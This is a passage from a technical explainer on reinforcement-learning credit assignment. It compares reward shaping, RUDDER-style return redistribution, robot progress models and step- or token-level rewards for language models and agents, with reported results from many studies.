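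Their remedy is to give a reward of 1 for completion and use the progress estimate as Φ in the shaping formula. On three real-world tasks, the average success rate was 85.0 per cent with this reward. Without the invariant shaping it was 41.3 per cent, and the robots settled into states that were nearly good enough. However, the program treats a task as complete when the same model's progress estimate reaches 0.95, so the robot is still rewarded for an unfinished task if the model scores it that high. The proof also assumes that the episode never ends, so that the last term shrinks to zero; for episodes that do end, Grześ's condition applies.

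### Five million marks from human raters

The closest large test with people is DeepMind's *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022), which trained agents in a simulated 3D house. Over five minutes, a person gave the agent tasks, such as putting a tissue roll on the bathtub, or asked it questions about the room. Raters then watched recordings and marked the moments when the agent made progress, such as picking up the right object or asking a relevant question, or regressed, such as dropping the object on the floor. The researchers collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode.

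They wanted comparisons instead of scores, but two free-form conversations in two different rooms are hard to compare. So they compared moments within one episode. Their reward model assigns a number U to everything that has happened up to a given time. For each pair of times in an episode, training depends on the marks in between:

- If all the marks are positive, it pushes the later U above the earlier one.
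- If all are negative, it pushes the later U below the earlier one.
- If there are no marks, it penalises the squared difference between the two.
- If the marks conflict, it skips the pair.

Inter-temporal Bradley–Terry is named after the model it uses to train U. The Bradley–Terry model is a standard formula for comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer one thing to another is a logistic function of the difference in U. The agent's reward at each step is the change U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ), where xₜ is everything observed up to time t.

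The agents first learned to imitate human players, then trained on this reward while continuing to imitate. In live sessions with people they succeeded 89 per cent of the time, which was 92 to 93 per cent of the human rate in the same role and significantly better than imitation alone. On a scripted test of putting one object next to another, the new training roughly doubled the success rate. Agents trained on hand-programmed rewards for such tests did well on the tests but poorly with people. After two rounds of feedback and retraining on building towers, the agent scored better than humans on that task.

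The researchers also used the marks more directly. At every step, an autoregressive model, which predicts each mark from what came before, predicted whether a rater would mark the step as positive, negative or not at all, and the agent received a reward of 1, −1 or 0 accordingly. This worked better than imitation but significantly worse than the inter-temporal model. Both methods used the same data, so the inter-temporal model's advantage comes from how it turns marks into rewards. One possible reason is that predicted marks don't telescope, so an agent could collect several positive marks for the same progress, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

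Unlike this method, a regression on scores would learn how much each step contributed. A rater would mark the coding agent's reading, patch and summary all as progress, without recording that they were worth 1, 5 and 2 points. The size of a gap in U depends mostly on how much raters agree. If 99 per cent of the marks on a kind of step are positive, the best-fitting gap is log(99/1), or 4.6; at 75 per cent it is 1.1. A trivial step that everyone approves of can therefore receive a larger reward than a vital one that raters dispute. The method also discards stretches with mixed marks, whereas the difference between two scores would give the net result. Only its rule for unmarked stretches is a regression on differences, with a target of zero.

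Abramson and colleagues warn that raters may concentrate on what is easy to judge in the moment. An agent might then avoid a step that raters usually mark as a regression, even when it is the only way to the goal. The discount factor of 0.96 may also make the agent short-sighted. Abramson and colleagues describe the aim as maximising the change in U over the episode, but when the differences in U are discounted at this rate, about 64 per cent of the weight on future levels of U falls on the next 25 steps.

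### Robots that learn from pairs of frames

Since 2025, robotics researchers have trained many reward models on pairs of moments from one episode. The model in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes two images from arbitrary points of a task and outputs a signed number, which is positive if the second image shows more progress. This approach is close to the cut-point loss, but the training targets for the robot models usually come from the timing of demonstrations, not from an evaluator's scores for unfinished work.

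Robo-Dopamine is the best-documented example. People mark the frame where each subtask of an expert demonstration ends. A program then picks the same number of frames from every subtask and assigns frame i out of M a progress of i/M. Every subtask therefore counts equally, however long or difficult it is. The training data are 35 million pairs of frames from about 3,400 hours of video.

Tan and colleagues decided against regressing on the plain difference in progress because errors accumulate when many predicted differences are added up, and the total can leave the range from 0 to 1. Their model predicts a fraction instead. For a step forward, this is the share of the remaining distance that the robot covered, so moving from 0.25 to 0.5 counts as one third. For a step back, it is the share of earlier progress that the robot lost. They also balance the pairs of frames by the size of the change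 and the time between the frames, and add pairs in which almost nothing changes, which in effect sets the distribution over cut points by hand.

One method estimates progress during a task by comparing each frame with the previous one, with the start and with the goal, then averaging the three results. Robots trained with the average succeeded 85.0 per cent of the time, compared with 70.0 per cent using only the frame-to-frame comparisons, 65.7 per cent using only the start and 62.5 per cent using only the goal. Neither short nor long gaps alone worked as well as the combination, as the analysis of noise would suggest, although the errors here are the network's own and the test covered only three tasks.

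The complete system reached 95.2 per cent on eight real-world tasks, compared with 68.0 per cent for ConRFT, an existing method rewarded only for success. On ten simulated tasks the final success rates were almost the same, at 81.0 and 79.9 per cent, but training with the shaped reward took 395 practice runs instead of 560 to get most of the way to the final rate. The simulated result is what one would expect if shaping speeds up learning without changing the goal.

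Other recent models combine differences with absolute estimates. *Robometer* (2026) labels frame t of a T-frame video with progress t/T and learns which of two whole episodes is better. *Event2Reward* (2026) combines time labels with relations between moments of the same episode. Its progress estimate, which serves as Φ for shaping, can fall when the robot loses earlier progress.

Targets based on time build in the assumption that later means better, which an evaluator's scores would not. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores were good enough to rank whole episodes, but the step-by-step rewards followed the usual course of an execution more closely than the actual state of the task. The smaller Robo-Dopamine model (3 billion parameters) detected fewer than half of the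 moments when a robot lost progress.

The training data may explain this, because Robo-Dopamine's examples of lost progress are pairs of frames from expert demonstrations in reverse order. Liang and colleagues, discussing the related practice of playing videos backwards, point out that a real setback, such as a dropped object, unfolds forwards in time. A model that has seen lost progress only as reversed success may not recognise a real setback. An evaluator who scored the episode just before and just after the drop would give the regression a negative target for the steps between those two scores.

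## What can be learned when only the finished episode is scored?

Sometimes nobody can score unfinished work. Ren and colleagues give the example of designing a molecule, whose properties can be measured only once the design is complete. Finished episodes still contain information about their middles, because they show how things usually turn out from a given point. A prefix predictor learns this from final scores alone:

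1. Draw an episode with final score G and cut it at step t, chosen at random (or use every step in turn).
2. Feed the model the prefix and record its guess of the final score, gₜ.
3. Adjust the model to reduce (G − gₜ)².

After training, the reward for step t is the change in the guess, gₜ − gₜ₋₁.

The training resembles the cut-point regression, except that here every prefix of an episode has the same target. Cutting a thousand episodes at a hundred points each gives a hundred thousand training examples, but only a thousand scores.

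### Why the best guess is an average

Episodes that begin in the same way can end with different scores. If the model guesses c for all of them, its expected squared error is

E[(G − c)²] = Var(G) + (E[G] − c)²

The model cannot change the variance, and the other term is zero when c is the average of G. So the best predictor is

gₜ = E[G | the first t steps]

which is the average final score of episodes that begin this way and that the data policy then finishes. If the model is flexible enough, it doesn't matter how often training uses each cut point, as long as it uses them all.

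The guess before a step must equal the average of the guesses after it, or it would not have been the right average. Under the data policy, the expected reward for every step is therefore zero. The changes also telescope, so an episode's rewards add up to G − g₀, where g₀ is the starting guess. (This assumes that the finished episode fully determines its score. If the evaluator is inconsistent, the last guess will miss G by some amount.)

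In the earlier example, half of the coding agent's episodes contain a good patch and score 8, while the rest contain a failed patch and score 3. The starting guess is 5.5.

| Step | Prefix-score differences, good patch | Prefix-score differences, failed patch | Change in guess, good patch | Change in guess, failed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch | 5 | 0 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
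| Tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods score the good patch 5 points higher than the failed one. But the predictor assigns zero reward to the reading and the summary, which this agent always includes. If the agent later began to skip summaries, the predictor's training data would contain no evidence of how much that lowers the score.

Predictors of the final score are better at crediting groundwork. Suppose careful reading raises the chance of a good patch to 90 per cent, skimming lowers it to 10 per cent, and the agent does each half the time. The predicted score then rises from 5.5 to 7.5 after careful reading and falls to 3.5 after skimming, so the two steps earn +2 and −2. An evaluator who scores only the work done so far may give both steps the same score.

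### Luck earns a reward too

Suppose an episode ends with a fair coin flip, worth 8 points for heads and 0 for tails. The best guess of the score before the flip is 4, so the flip gets a reward of +4 or −4, even though the agent had no influence on it. A test server that crashes at random could have the same effect on a coding agent's rewards.

These payments average out to zero. They help by assigning luck to the step where it happened, which keeps it out of the rewards for earlier steps. With a single late score, the weight on every action would include the result of the coin flip.

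However, the benefit disappears if the learner adds up all later rewards, as the REINFORCE update with step rewards does. The weight on the action at step t is then

(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) + (gₜ₊₁ − gₜ) + … + (G − g_{T−1}) = G − gₜ₋₁

This is the late score minus a baseline, so the coin's outcome again affects every weight. To gain more than a good baseline provides, the learner has to rely mainly on the reward for the step itself. That works when the expected later rewards are zero. The guess gₜ₋₁ is the same whatever the agent does next, so the immediate reward ranks the available actions by their average final score, as the advantage does. But these are the average scores when the data policy finishes the episode.

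### Credit depends on who finishes the episode

Suppose the coding agent can make a small fix, which always scores 6, or attempt a rewrite, which scores 10 if it works and 2 if it fails. At first the agent chooses each option half the time, and one rewrite in four works. Rewrites therefore average 4 and the starting guess is 5, so choosing the small fix earns +1 and choosing the rewrite earns −1.

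Training improves the agent until three in four rewrites work. Rewrites now score 8 on average, which makes them the better choice, but the old predictor still gives −1 for choosing one. Later in the episode, it gives +6 if the rewrite works and −2 if it fails. These later rewards averaged 0 for the old agent but average 4 for the improved one. Adding the −1 gives the rewrite an expected total of 3, compared with 1 for the small fix.

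With the stale predictor, an agent that counts only the immediate reward makes the wrong choice, but one that counts all later rewards still makes the right one. So counting only the immediate reward removes the most noise but also most needs an up-to-date predictor, and updating the predictor requires newly scored episodes.

Differences between prefix scores do not become outdated in this way, because an evaluator who judges only the work done so far gives a half-finished rewrite the same score no matter who will finish it.

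A stale prediction does more harm when it replaces the final score. *Divergent Paths* (2026) uses a prefix predictor to stop some runs of language-model agents early and takes the predicted score as their result, so those runs have no real score to correct the prediction.

### How RUDDER works

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed RUDDER to reward each step according to how much the predicted score changes at that step. Their predictor is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads an episode one step at a time and stores information in memory cells. They removed the parts that let the network forget, so it keeps what it has stored. Its prediction then tends to change only when it stores something new, and that step receives the reward.

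Arjona-Medina and colleagues also had to stop the network from predicting the score from the last state alone. In a game where the agent needs a key to open a door, the last state may show that the agent has the key. A network could then predict the score without crediting the step where the agent picked the key up, a problem they call "explaining away". They therefore feed the network the changes between consecutive states instead of the states themselves. The key then appears only at the step where the agent takes it, and the network has to keep that information in memory.

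In the version for Atari video games, the loss is

(G − g_T)² + (1/10) · [average over t of (G − gₜ)² + extra terms]

The main loss, (G − g_T)², applies only to the complete sequence. The average over t is the prefix-predictor loss with every step used as a cut point. The extra terms train the network to predict its own guess ten steps ahead, the value of the current action, and the game's ordinary rewards over the next 10 and 50 frames. These terms encourage the network to store important events early.

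RUDDER sets the guess before the first step to zero, so the first step's reward is the first guess. At the end it adds a correction, G − g_T, for the error in the last guess, so the rewards in every episode add up to G. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two problems return-equivalent if every policy has the same expected total reward in both, and such problems have the same best policies. With the correction and without discounting, even a poor predictor leaves the best policies unchanged. A poor predictor can still slow learning, and the guarantee doesn't apply to an agent that looks only at immediate rewards.

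They call a redistribution optimal if the expected later rewards are zero at every point. For a given policy, they prove that this happens exactly when the expected reward for step t is

Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where Q is the average final score after an action in the original problem. This is the change in the best guess, written in the terms of reinforcement learning. If the score is only pass or fail, it is the change in the probability of passing.

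With an optimal redistribution, the agent can learn an action's value by averaging its immediate rewards. But these rewards depend on the previous step as well as the current one, so a reward model of the form r(s,a) cannot in general reproduce them. When the redistribution isn't optimal, one proposed remedy is to estimate the expected later rewards separately and add them back.

### How well it did in tests

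A task called The Choice shows what the method is good at. The agent's first action puts it on one of two branches, one of which carries a bonus. After that it drifts at random between states, some of which add to or subtract from the final score, and these random amounts cancel on average. Arjona-Medina and colleagues counted the episodes that each method needed to learn the better first action, averaged over 100 trials:

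| Steps until the score | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

Long delays slow Q-learning because it is a temporal-difference method. Monte Carlo does worse on longer episodes because they contain more randomness. RUDDER's learning time hardly changed, as expected if the predictor assigns the effect of each chance event to the step where it occurred.

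Another task, Trace-Back, tests how fast information travels backwards. Only the first two of 20 moves matter, and the right ones lose 50 points at once but earn 150 at the end. RUDDER needed about 1,000 to 1,200 episodes. Potential-based shaping needed about 184,000 when it used the network's predictions as Φ, and about 36,000 in its best variant. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute the difference to the late reward, which shaping leaves in place. They left out Monte Carlo, which they acknowledge solves this task very quickly. In a third task, where an agent must defuse a bomb before running away from it, RUDDER was again the fastest at every delay.

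The results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. The researchers added RUDDER to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, and ran each game with three random seeds. The agent used the redistributed rewards only to the extent that the network's final predictions were accurate. RUDDER ended with the higher score in 29 games and plain PPO in 23, which is not far from an even split. The gains were large in four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards:

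| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |

Some of the drops in score were just as large. In Gopher the score fell from 102,916 to 23,367, and in Hero from 32,383 to 15,068. Arjona-Medina and colleagues traced most failures to the LSTM, which produced spurious rewards in Hero, explained away the important actions in Double Dunk and overfitted to the first levels of Qbert. More generally, they note that the network takes extra time to train, which may not be worthwhile when rewards aren't delayed, and that it has trouble with very long sequences.

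### Do the errors cancel?

The final score is hard to predict from an early prefix because most of the episode has yet to happen. In the coin example, even the best possible guess has an average squared error of 16 until the flip. *Policy-DRIFT* (2026) has the same difficulty with a predictor that steers a generative model towards states with low drag. The predictor learns to estimate the final reward from every intermediate state, but early states are mostly noise, so the training gives late states more weight. Training each guess to match the next one would avoid predicting so far ahead, but errors could then build up from one guess to the next.

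Arjona-Medina and colleagues reply that the guesses don't have to be accurate as long as the changes between them are. Two neighbouring guesses use nearly the same memory and the same expectations about the future, so they tend to be wrong by similar amounts, and subtracting one from the other removes the error they share. The researchers report that when RUDDER had solved a task, the network's error was still too large for its guesses to work as a value function.

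The argument is sound but has a limit. For a predictor that simply averages past scores, the errors cancel completely if every episode contains the same step, because the averages before and after it cover the same episodes. But the steps that matter are those that differ between episodes. Suppose half of 64 episodes contain a good patch, and a coin flip moves each score up or down by 4 points. The prediction before the patch averages all 64 scores, while the prediction after a good patch averages only 32. The change between the two predictions is typically off by 0.5 points. It would be off by 0.87 if their errors were independent, so less than half of the error has cancelled. A neural network can also react to something irrelevant, as in Hero, which produces an error at a single step with nothing to cancel it.

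### Learning from a handful of demonstrations

Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2022), in *Align-RUDDER*, replaced the LSTM because it needs many examples, while people can often provide only a few good demonstrations. Their method borrows sequence alignment from biology, where researchers line up related proteins to find the parts that they share:

1. Group similar changes of state into a small number of events, so that each demonstration becomes a sequence of events.
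2. Align the demonstrations, with the scoring set so that rare events line up.
3. Build a profile that records which events belong at which position.
4. Align each prefix of a new episode with the profile, and reward every step in proportion to the change in the alignment score.

A scaling factor matches the rewards to the demonstrations' average score, and a final correction makes them add up to G, as in RUDDER.

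In a simple game where the agent must collect a key and open a chest, Patil and colleagues trained both models on 2, 5 or 10 episodes. They counted an important step as detected if its reward was above the episode's average. Alignment detected 96 per cent of these steps and the LSTM 46 per cent. In the video game Minecraft, an agent trained with the method mined a diamond, though not often.

The profile measures how closely an agent follows the demonstrations' shared strategy, which isn't the same as predicting the score. An agent that finds a different but equally good strategy would receive little credit during the episode, and most of its reward would come from the final correction.

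### A comparison from 2026

RUDDER's original paper opens with the example of someone who repairs watches for sale and must decide which brands are worth repairing. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, turned this into a test. The agent sees one of four brands and decides whether to repair the watch. Its actions over the next 50 steps have no effect, but random events during transport reduce the final payment. Repairing is profitable for two brands and loses money for the other two. The average gain or loss is only 1.5 to 3.5 points, while the random transport losses vary by about 11.

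Selvakumar compared his own implementation of RUDDER with a method that looks for the decisive step directly. It counts how often each part of the state changes under each action and uses a statistical test to find the parts that the agent controls. It then averages the whole score for each brand and choice. Each method ran with 20 random seeds until 95 per cent of the last 750 decisions were correct:

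| Method | Mean episodes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 3,327 | 1,603 to 10,936 |
| Causal test and averaging | 1,532 | 1,196 to 7,757 |

RUDDER succeeded in every run, but it took more than twice as long on average, and the difference was statistically significant. Both methods ended at about 95 per cent because the runs stopped there, so the test compares only their speed.

The winning method suits this task unusually well because the state has five parts, there are two actions, and a single decision matters. Nineteen of its 20 runs finished within 25 episodes of one another, probably because it follows a fixed schedule. It tries each choice at least 60 times for each brand, which takes at least 480 episodes, and then needs about 700 correct decisions to bring the average up to 95 per cent. It doesn't remove any of the random variation that transport adds to the scores. Once the agent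 knows which decision matters, simply averaging the scores can be faster than training a network to account for everything else.

Another recent method finds the important steps without a predictor. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) gave a language model the record of an episode and asked which earlier events explained the outcome. They then moved the reward to those events without changing its total. They tested the method in Crafter, a survival game, and gave all rewards at the end of the episode. It beat both PPO and LaRe, which fits scores using features designed by a language model. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps, it collected about twice as much reward as LaRe. They did not compare it with RUDDER in that game. The method uses the language model's existing knowledge of how tools and materials depend on one another, so it doesn't have to learn these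 links from scored episodes, but if the model's explanation is wrong, the reward goes to the wrong events.

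## How is this done for language models and agents?

A language model that writes an answer is an agent whose actions are tokens. Its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. The environment only adds each new token to the text. The whole answer is the episode, and the score is given at the last token. For software agents, which also run commands and read the results, a step is usually a whole turn.

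Much current training doesn't split the score among steps. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same prompt several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and weights every token in the answer by the result. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) calls a whole-answer score a "trivial" process reward, because the entire answer counts as one step.

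The traditional alternative is to label the steps. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes it, each training solution is labeled with the position of its first wrong step. The model learns to give every step before that one a high probability of being correct, and the wrong step a low probability. Training ignores later steps because it is unclear what "correct" means after an error. Human labels are expensive, and *FreePRM* (2025) notes that automatic ones take a lot of computation and can be noisy. Most of the methods below therefore start from scores or comparisons of whole answers.

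### Differences between a reward model's outputs

A standard reward model for language is itself a language model that outputs a number after every token. Developers train it on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, and use only the number after the last token. In 2024, Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, put the other numbers to use. If R is the reward model's output and x is the prompt, the reward for token t is

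R(x, y₁…yₜ) − R(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

These differences add up to R(x, y) − R(x) because the intermediate terms cancel. The second term depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it leaves the best policy unchanged. The method needs no extra training and very little computation. In one example, a model answers a question about whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. Its answer begins with "Yes" and scores 0.8. Ordinary training assigns the 0.8 to the end of the answer, while RED gives the largest share to "Yes".

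If the learner adds up all later rewards, RED only supplies a different baseline, as a prefix predictor does. It can do more with PPO, which usually gives nearby rewards more influence than distant ones.

In either case, the method relies on outputs from the middle of an answer, which ordinary training does not use. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested how informative these outputs are by giving reward models only the first half of each answer. Seven ordinary models picked the preferred answer 48 to 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. With whole answers, they were right 84 to 94 per cent of the time.

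Li and colleagues also added random noise, about as large as the rewards' normal spread within an answer, to the token rewards and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. Training still went better than with a single late reward. They take this as evidence that the method is robust, but it also suggests that much of the benefit did not come from accurate credit for individual tokens.

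Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, used the same differences as rewards at the ends of sentences. With a model of 3 billion parameters, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 55 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the ordinary reward at the end of the answer. The answers were also less than half as long, and after a correction for length the differences had a slightly higher win rate than the ordinary reward, 58 per cent against 56. The two rewards had the same total, apart from a constant for each prompt, so the differences changed the course of training but not its goal.

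Qiu and colleagues' own method trains the outputs at sentence boundaries. Simply adding up the differences wouldn't do this, because the intermediate outputs cancel and the loss would still depend only on the last one. So they give each sentence cᵢ a weight wᵢ:

whole score = Σᵢ wᵢ · [R(x, c₁…cᵢ) − R(x, c₁…cᵢ₋₁)]

The network learns the weights by comparing each prefix with the complete answer. Because the weights are unequal, the intermediate outputs no longer cancel, and comparisons of whole answers can train every one of these outputs. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, this model was 2.7 per cent more accurate than an ordinary reward model.

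### Training every token to predict the final score

Nikulkov, who works at Meta, turned the reward model into a prefix predictor, so that its output at every token estimates its output at the end. The method, temporally coherent reward modelling, adds two terms to the usual loss. If Rₖ is the output after k tokens and R_K is the final output, they are

- the lookahead term, Σₖ (Rₖ − R_K)², which pulls every output towards the final one;
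- the smoothness term, Σₖ (Rₖ₋₁ − Rₖ)², which pulls every output towards the next one.

In both terms, training adjusts only the first quantity and treats the second as a fixed target, because otherwise poor early guesses would pull the final score towards them. In Nikulkov's tests, accuracy on whole answers fell faster when the lookahead target was not held fixed.

The lookahead term is the prefix-predictor loss with the reward model's final output, instead of the evaluator's score, as the target. The smoothness term works like temporal-difference learning. The ideal solution to both is the average final output over the answer's possible continuations.

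The paper's method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's half-answer accuracy from 60.1 per cent with ordinary training to 88.9 per cent. The model's accuracy on whole answers stayed at about 93.5 per cent. The paper's headline result is a rise from 50 to 88.9 per cent, but the 50 is the rough level of ordinary models in general.

A reward model can pick the winner from half an answer without knowing which sentences mattered, since the general style may be enough. In one example, though, the reward model did assign credit to a single step. When a model listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers wrote 10 instead of 8, the reward model's output fell sharply at the mistake, then partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

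ProcessBench tests this more directly by measuring whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must locate the first error, and on correct solutions, where it must recognise that there is none. A version of the reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained only on whether final answers were right, reached an average F1 of 44.9, the best result among the compared models that had no step labels. A model trained on step labels reached 78.3, but it was also nine times larger.

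Nikulkov then used the model in PPO training to supply both the final reward and the baseline. The resulting language model was about as good as one trained the ordinary way, with a judge preferring the new one in 33.7 per cent of cases and the ordinary one in 34.3 per cent. Using a single frozen model for both the reward and the baseline cut peak memory use by 27 per cent and the time per training step by 19 per cent. PPO still received its reward at the last token, so this experiment doesn't show whether rewards for single tokens would have helped.

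### Step rewards from a ratio of probabilities

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step rewards from the form of the reward model itself. They take two copies of a language model, train one (π) and leave the other (π_ref) as it was. The reward for an answer is

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where β is a scaling constant. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm turns the reward into a sum with one term per token:

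r(y) = Σₜ β log [π(yₜ | earlier text) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier text)]

Training fits the sum of the per-token terms to labels for whole answers, and each term serves as the reward for its token. This is again return decomposition, with a special formula for the step rewards.

The formula has a useful property that an ordinary sum of step rewards lacks. A short calculation shows that the rewards up to any cut point add up to

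β log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

where the average is over all the ways π_ref might finish the text. The partial sum is therefore a kind of average of the possible final rewards, with extra weight on the good endings. This holds even before training, because the probabilities that π gives to all the possible endings always add up to 1. So the model's outputs in the middle of an answer automatically fit its outputs at the end. They are correct only if the model scores all those endings correctly, including ones that nobody labelled.

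Yuan and colleagues trained their models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, then used the models to choose the best of up to 64 solutions to new problems. The models beat their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, a method that labels steps automatically, with less than 1/38 of its training data. Adding step labels did not improve the results further. The test measured only how well the models chose between finished solutions, which is easier than giving useful rewards during training.

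Nikulkov compared the ratio method with temporally coherent and ordinary training on the same preference data. Each cell gives the accuracy on half answers, then on whole answers, in per cent:

| Base model | Ordinary | Probability ratio | Temporally coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 52.3 / 86.5 | 75.3 / 79.8 | 57.6 / 86.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 52.0 / 90.3 | 77.8 / 83.0 | 74.3 / 90.4 |
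| Qwen3, 32 billion | 60.1 / 93.5 | 78.3 / 82.6 | 88.9 / 93.6 |

The ratio is much better on half answers when the model is small, but it is 7 to 11 points less accurate on whole answers. The two methods scored nearly the same on ProcessBench, at 43.2 and 44.9.

### Restarting from a cut point

The most direct way to find out how promising an unfinished answer is, is to finish it several times. From cut point k, the model writes M continuations with scores G₁ to G_M, and the value of the prefix is their average:

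Vₖ = (G₁ + … + G_M) / M

The reward for the steps between two cut points is the difference between their values. Each value estimates the average final score from that point, as a prefix predictor does, but without a trained network. The estimates cannot go out of date, because the current model writes the continuations. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, such rewards are also harder to exploit than learned ones.

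Math-Shepherd, published in 2023, labels each step of a solution by how likely it is to lead to the right answer, then trains a process reward model on the labels. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting the data takes 38.8 times as much computation as training a reward model for whole answers.

Small differences take more computation to measure. Suppose a step raises the chance of a correct answer from 50 to 60 per cent. To measure that difference with a typical error of 5 percentage points, the model would have to finish the answer about 200 times from just before the step and another 200 times from just after it. Many steps need fewer continuations because the outcome is already nearly certain. In one example in *RREDCoT*, the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 0.1 after about five continuations. Even so, restarting from up to 40 cut points in answers to 30 competition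 problems took 100 hours of GPU time. Stopping long continuations early saves computation, but it also discards many that would have reached the right answer, so the estimated values are too low.

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, propose a cheaper version called TRePO, which can use random cut points:

1. Pick a few tokens in the answer at random.
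2. Write several continuations from each and score them.
3. Average the scores at each cut point and take the differences between neighbours.
4. Fill in the tokens between the cut points by linear interpolation.

To save computation, continuations from a later cut point also count towards the averages at earlier ones, which shrinks the differences between those averages. If equally many continuations start from each of the last two cut points, half of the scores in the earlier point's average come from the later point, so the measured difference is half of the true one. The distortion is greater at earlier points.

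For agents, the need to restore the outside environment is a further reason to look for methods that don't need new runs.

### Dividing a chain of thought into segments

*RREDCoT* rewards segments of a model's written reasoning without generating anything new. It first chooses the cut points:

1. Cut the reasoning at simple markers such as line breaks.
2. Measure the entropy of each segment, meaning how uncertain the model was about what to write there.
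3. Merge the two neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy, and repeat until the desired number remains.

The remaining cuts tend to fall where the reasoning could have gone in several directions. At each cut, the program measures how likely the model would be to write the correct answer, or a known correct solution, if it stopped thinking there. A segment's share of the reward is the increase in these two probabilities, scaled by the total over all segments. Measuring the probability of existing text takes much less computation than generating new text.

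The method improved a 4-billion-parameter model on four of five mathematics tests, compared with GRPO:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

The gains are modest. An AIME competition has 30 problems, so the largest improvement is less than two problems. Redistribution also made training take 1.5 to 2 times as much computation, and GRPO might have caught up if it had run for longer. RREDCoT also used worked solutions, whereas GRPO only checked the final answers, which may explain some of the improvement.

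*RREDCoT* relies on RUDDER's theorem that redistributing a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it only loosely meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem applies when the learner counts all later rewards, whereas in *RREDCoT* each token's weight depends only on its own segment's share. In its main experiment, *RREDCoT* also scales the shares so that their absolute values add up to 1. If some shares are negative, their sum is then less than 1, which changes the total reward.

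### The case for a single score

He et al. argue that learning token rewards is unnecessary. They prove that if an answer's score is the sum of unknown token rewards, a training update that uses only the whole score has the same expected value as one that uses the true token rewards. As with REINFORCE, the rewards from before an action add only noise. If the goal is simply a high expected score, the result holds even when the score isn't a sum.

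The theorem covers only the average update, but the main purpose of step rewards is to reduce how much single updates vary. He and his colleagues themselves expect methods with a separate baseline for each point in the answer to train more smoothly than GRPO, because a promising half-finished proof should have a different baseline from a hopeless one. Their argument is therefore stronger against training a model to guess token rewards than against estimating how well an answer is going.

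They also ask whether the successes of token rewards come from assigning credit more finely or from extra information the method adds. They suggest that if the information is responsible, developers can add it to the whole-episode score without changing the training algorithm.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, do almost exactly that for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their judge, a 9-billion-parameter model, turns a run into a text timeline and looks up details in single screenshots. It then scores the run as a whole and sorts each step into one of nine classes, each with a fixed score. The reward for a run of N steps is

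R = run score + (2/N) · (sum of the step scores)

GRPO compares the overall score across several runs of the same task and gives every step in a run the same weight. In a test with presentation software, adding step scores raised the success rate on new tasks from 33.6 to 38.8 per cent. This gain is a little under twice the typical random difference between two training runs, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

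Wan and colleagues also tried giving each step its own score on top of R. Success fell in four of six settings and rose in the other two. On operating-system tasks, it fell by 10.0 points with one base model and rose by 10.3 with another.

A likely reason is that the judge is much less reliable when scoring steps than when scoring whole runs. On a deliberately difficult set of runs, it found only a third of the wrong steps, and more than half of the steps it marked as wrong were fine. Averaging the step scores cancels some of these errors, while separate rewards pass all of them on to the agent. The separate rewards also ignored a step's later consequences, because its extra reward depended only on its own score. A method that credited a step for the good steps it made possible might do better.

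### When step rewards help

The fairest tests keep the reward model the same and change only whether the agent gets one reward or many. Three of the projects above ran such a test. The rows for Li and colleagues give the share of answers that GPT-4 rated better than the starting model's, minus the share it rated worse. Those for Qiu and colleagues give the length-corrected win rate against the starting model, and those for Wan and colleagues give the success rate on new tasks.

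| Study and trained model | One reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, LLaMA 7B | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.0 |
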